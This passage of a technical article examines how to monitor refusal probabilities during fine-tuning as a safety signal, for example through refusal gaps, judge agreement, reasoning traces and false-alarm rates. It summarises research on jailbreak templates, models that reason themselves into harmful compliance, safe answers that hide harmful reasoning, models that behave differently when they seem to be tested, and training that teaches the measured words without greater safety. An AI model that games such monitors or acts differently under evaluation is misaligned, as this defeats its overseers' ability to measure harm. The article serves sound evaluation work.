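The last figure is lower for Qwen mainly because Qwen refused only about 1% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama. The rarer refusals are, the larger the share of these openings that lead to something else. If Llama's refusal rate on these questions fell from 10% to 1%, its probability of opening with "I" would fall only from about 11.5% to 2.7%. The 99.5% is also partly circular, because most of the phrases that define a refusal begin with "I".

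The match is weaker when a language model judges the complete response. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. About 88% of the judged refusals began that way, but the log-probability separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUC of only 0.764. It was low even for prompts the model refused, so it could help rank prompts but could not replace a measured refusal rate.

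The first word of a response sometimes doesn't show whether the model is refusing or complying. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) paired harmful requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that succeeded. Both responses began with the same word in 10.0% of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% of 1,504 pairs for Gemma-2-2B. Most of these cases came from a few types of jailbreak, so a tester can often predict where a first-word score will fail and score a longer opening for those types.

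The best remedy is to check the proxy against judged responses from the starting checkpoint, separately for each model, and to repeat the check whenever the score changes. The judge needs checking too. Howard and colleagues compared their panel of automated refusal judges with three human annotators on 50 responses. The panel agreed with the majority of annotators on 45 and classified the other five as refusals when most annotators did not.

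### When a model declines in new words

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that would probably have caused a false alarm. The paper tests SafeInfer, a defence that strengthens activations linked to safety and lowers the probability of tokens that an unsafe model favours. On one set of harmful requests, SafeInfer cut the share of DeepSeek-R1 7B's responses containing refusal keywords from 52% to 24%. Yet one judge rated 66% of the responses safe, up from 53%, and a second judge rated 73% safe with and without SafeInfer. The model's probability of opening with similar refusal phrases would likely have fallen too.

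Labeling each sampled response for both refusal and harm reveals responses that state a refusal and then help anyway. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses a separate judge for each label. Its refusal label depends only on whether the model states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. These responses therefore still count as refusals, and the harm label is needed to identify them.

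| | Judged harmless | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal statement | Ordinary refusal | Refusal followed by harm |
| Contains no refusal statement | Safe answer or indirect refusal | Open compliance |

If the score falls while responses move from the top left to the bottom left, the alarm is false. The tester should then add the new wording to the phrase list and recompute the score for every saved checkpoint. Using the longer list only for later checkpoints would create an artificial jump in the score.

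The failure that Tian and colleagues observed is a move from the top left to the top right. A score based only on the response's opening misses this failure, but prefilling a refusal at each checkpoint and judging what follows can reveal it. Complying openings also need checking because they can lead to empty answers. Fixed word lists need checking too, since Park and colleagues' lists were nearly useless for some attacks on Qwen.

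### Scores that rank jailbreaks backwards

Some safety scores use a model's internal activity to estimate how harmful a request is. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) shows that such a score can detect harmful requests well and still rank jailbreaks in the wrong order.

Researchers wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates, such as a role-play or a claim of special authority. This raised the share of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B from 5% to 27%. They had trained their main score to recognise harmful requests from the model's attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. The score still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones with an AUC of 0.803. But its AUC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.220, which means that successful attacks usually received lower harm scores than failed ones.

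A filter based on this score would mostly stop attacks that were going to fail anyway. With a threshold that blocked about 5% of harmless requests, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and only 14.8% of the successful ones.

Luo and colleagues also tested a score based on first-token logits, which compared eight refusing words with six affirmative ones at every layer. Its AUC for predicting attack success was 0.248. The score was built to detect harmful requests, so it probably treated strong evidence of refusal as a sign of danger, while a refusal monitor would treat it as a sign of safety. Reversing the score gives an AUC of 0.752, so weaker signs of refusal did tend to accompany successful attacks.

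The direction is not dependable, though. On Mistral, which already complied with most of the plain requests, the attention-based score did no better than guessing. A developer therefore has to check any score against what the model then writes. When Luo and colleagues retrained a classifier on the same internal features, with attack outcomes as labels, its AUC rose to 0.930, and it was still 0.875 on template types left out of training. Under a stricter judge, which counted 14 successes instead of 27, the 0.930 fell to 0.883.

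### Damage to a few requests

An average score can look healthy while a few requests suffer badly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study this problem in fine-tuning. They take a fixed safe response to each request and measure how much less probable training has made it:

damage = log P(safe response | x) at the start − log P(safe response | x) now

The average damage can provably stay within a limit μ while a share α of the requests exceeds a threshold τ, provided that α × τ is less than μ. Suppose that the safe response becomes 55 times less probable for six out of 300 requests, which counts as a damage of 4 for each. If the other 294 do not change, the average damage is only 0.08. If the damage on each of those 294 falls by 0.1 instead, the average is −0.018, and the model looks safer than it did at the start.

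Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the number of damaged requests instead of the average:

share of requests with damage above τ ≤ α

This limit is called a chance constraint. The method adjusts a training step only when the step might break the limit. Because the count of damaged requests changes in jumps, which makes it hard to use in training, the method replaces it with a smooth function that is never smaller than the count.

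In one test, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest taught a Qwen model to classify the sentiment of a text. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 35.0% to 54.6%, while constrained fine-tuning left it at 34.0%. However, the constraint can also reduce performance on the intended task. When that task was mathematics, accuracy was 26.7% with the constraint and 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

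A monitor can count damaged requests in the same way without changing how the model trains. The choice of α matters because allowing 5% of requests to exceed the threshold, as Entesari and Fazlyab did, would miss the six requests in the example, which make up only 2%. Reporting the count separately for each topic would help if the damage were concentrated in one topic, such as weapons.

### Decisions made while reasoning

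A reasoning model may decide whether to comply while it writes its reasoning, before the answer begins. The probability of complying is then an average over every reasoning trace the model could write:

P(comply | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(comply | x, r), over all possible traces r

Nobody can list all the traces, so the tester averages over a sample of them from the current checkpoint. Suppose a model has only two possible traces for a request:

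| Trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of complying after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Assumes a harmless purpose | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The total probability is 8.1%. A tester who scored only the more likely trace would report 0.1%, about 80 times too low. Averaging the refusal gaps would also underestimate the total, because the weighted average of 6.9 and −1.4 is 6.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2%.

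If further training makes the second trace three times as likely, the probability of complying rises to 24%, even though neither number in the third column has changed. A monitor that reused saved traces would miss this increase, so the tester has to sample new ones at every checkpoint. A sample of twenty would still miss the second trace about 12% of the time at its original 10% probability.

With these extra samples, the score saves much less compute. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from which trace the model writes. Computing the probability of complying after each trace, instead of sampling one answer, reduces the number of traces needed by only about 23%. The reduction is larger when compliance is rare after every trace.

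A model's reasoning sometimes leads it to comply with a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes a model that is asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details, and its reasoning suggests that the user may be a security professional. The paper compares models before and after reasoning training on harmless material, mostly mathematics and code. Attack success rates rose from below 5% to between 60 and 95%. Yet when asked, the reasoning models tested could still label 95 to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

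Experiments on activations also show that the reasoning trace influences refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering a reasoning model's activations away from refusal reversed 39% of refusals when the original trace was kept, but 94% when the model wrote a new trace under steering.

The result also depends on where in the response a tester takes the measurement. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimates a model's inclination to refuse from its activations at each token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, so a score taken partway through would have been falsely reassuring.

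A model's reasoning trace can contain harmful help even if its answer is safe. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, judged traces and answers separately in five models. Under ordinary prompts, the two disagreed on safety in 0 to 26% of responses on one set of harmful requests and 6 to 22% on another. When the researchers prefilled a Gemma model's reasoning with harmful text, the safety rate of its reasoning fell from 89.1% to 52.1%, but that of its answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%, so a score based only on the answers would barely have changed.

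Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer gives harmful help. Turning on reasoning in four sizes of Qwen3, without changing the weights, raised the share of unsafe responses by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. They also report how many responses contain a final answer. One model answered only 63.8% of the requests in one test, and counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

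### Requests that look like tests

A model that recognised a safety test could keep refusing the test requests while complying with similar ones from users. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier measure, the compliance gap, which compares how often a model complies when it believes someone is monitoring it with how often it complies when it does not.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a prompt's format alone can change refusal probabilities. Epifantsev and colleagues took multiple-choice versions of questions that Llama usually refused in open form. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability of the refusing token from about 0.5 to 0.05. They also cite Devbunova (2026), who found that classifiers meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test mostly track the format of benchmark prompts.

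A tester can write each request in two versions, one in the usual benchmark style and one as part of an ordinary conversation, and track the difference between their scores during training. If the difference grows, the model may be learning to treat tests differently, or its sensitivity to format may have changed. Judging a sample of the model's responses in realistic conversations can show whether users face more harm, but this kind of comparison cannot rule out that the model recognises both versions as tests.

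### Training on the score

A score becomes less informative once a developer trains the model to improve it, because the model can learn to produce the measured words without becoming safer in general. Most attacks still succeeded against Tian and colleagues' defence, which preserved the probabilities at the first position.

Experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab give another reason for caution, because training models on safe responses did not consistently reduce harmful ones. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they trained three models on 5,000 safe responses, which directly raises the kind of probability their damage measure uses. The share of harmful responses fell from 43.0% to 35.0% in the smaller Qwen model, but it rose from 43.4% to 54.6% in the larger one and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

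A developer should therefore keep some requests, and at least one type of measure, out of training. Using the score to choose which checkpoint to release has an effect similar to training on it, though weaker, so the final check should use requests that weren't used to make that choice.

### What a commercial interface hides

Testers outside the company may have to use a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. These limits can vary between models and change over time, so testers should record them with every measurement.

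If the complying token is not on the list, the tester knows only that it is no more probable than the last token shown. For example, if the refusing token has a probability of 99.9% and the last token on the list has 0.01%, the refusal gap must be at least 9.2. The tester could not see the gap fall from 16 to 10, which is the kind of early movement a monitor should detect.

Latif and colleagues note that proprietary models usually hide their reasoning traces too. Without the trace, an outside tester cannot compute the probability of the answer that follows it. Repeated sampling still works, because the model writes a new hidden trace for each response. For rarer failures, the developer would have to compute the score internally and share the results.

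### Testing the monitor on complete training runs

A fair test starts by holding the requests and their format, the word lists, the sampling settings and the judge constant, so that only the model changes. It should also store each score with its request's identifier. Luo and colleagues found that their software had resumed an interrupted evaluation by counting saved results, which attached some scores and responses to the wrong requests. In a comparison of two checkpoints, an error like this could look like a sudden change in the model.

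The tester then compares each request's score with its score at the starting checkpoint. Suppose refusal gaps vary between requests with a standard deviation of 4, but the changes during training have a standard deviation of 1. With 300 fixed requests, the standard error of the average change is about 0.06, compared with about 0.33 if the tester drew new requests each time.

Behaviour must be measured just as carefully. When Latif and colleagues ran greedy decoding twice on the same checkpoints, one model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the baseline's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. They based their main results on eight sampled responses per request instead. The tester should also decide in advance whether harm must stay above its threshold to count, or only cross it.

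Benign training runs serve as controls. They show how far the score moves when a model learns a new style, language or task without becoming more harmful. But Yong and Bach's results show that training on harmless data can still make a model harmful, so the tester must judge responses from these runs too. If the model has become harmful, the tester should group that run with the damaged ones.

The tester sets the alarm threshold on one group of control runs and tests it on another. The threshold should depend on the largest fall in the signal over each run, because every checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% at each of 50 independent checkpoints, 39% of safe runs would trigger at least one. The test should also include new models and datasets, since Luo and colleagues found that a fixed threshold can stop working on new prompts even when the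 ranking stays fairly accurate.

Estimating a monitor's false-alarm rate takes many control runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 20 control runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 control runs without a false alarm. Checkpoints from the same run are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

The main alternative to the refusal gap is a refusal rate estimated by sampling with the same compute. Suppose the refusal gap takes three seconds per checkpoint, on hardware that generates 10,000 tokens a second. Ignoring the time needed to read the requests, the same hardware could sample about 1,500 openings of 20 tokens in that time, or five for each of 300 requests. In the model with two possible openings, these samples would include on average about 3.7 compliances at a gap of 6 and 0.5 at a gap of 8. The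 refusal gap therefore has a clear advantage only when compliance is rarer than roughly one in a thousand.

Both monitors need thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate, and the report should show lead time beside false alarms and missed runs. These invented results show why:

| Monitor | Damaged runs with a warning | Average lead in those runs | Average lead, counting missed runs as zero | False alarms |
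|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap | 3 of 10 | 200 steps | 60 steps | 1 of 20 |
| Sampled refusal rate | 9 of 10 | 100 steps | 90 steps | 1 of 20 |

The refusal gap missed seven of the ten failures, and it looks twice as good if the report includes only the runs where it gave a warning.

The strongest evidence against a probability monitor would be that, in new training runs, it warns no earlier than the sampled refusal rate at the same compute and false-alarm rate. Beating greedy decoding would not be enough. If the probability score and the sampled refusal rate were equally good and never tied, the probability score would still warn first in at least eight of ten damaged runs about 5.5% of the time, and in at least nine about 1% of the time. Finding no difference in a small test would be inconclusive, so the tester should decide beforehand how much earlier the probability score must warn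 to be useful, such as one checkpoint interval. If the whole confidence interval for the extra lead time falls below that amount, the developer should use the sampled refusal rate instead.
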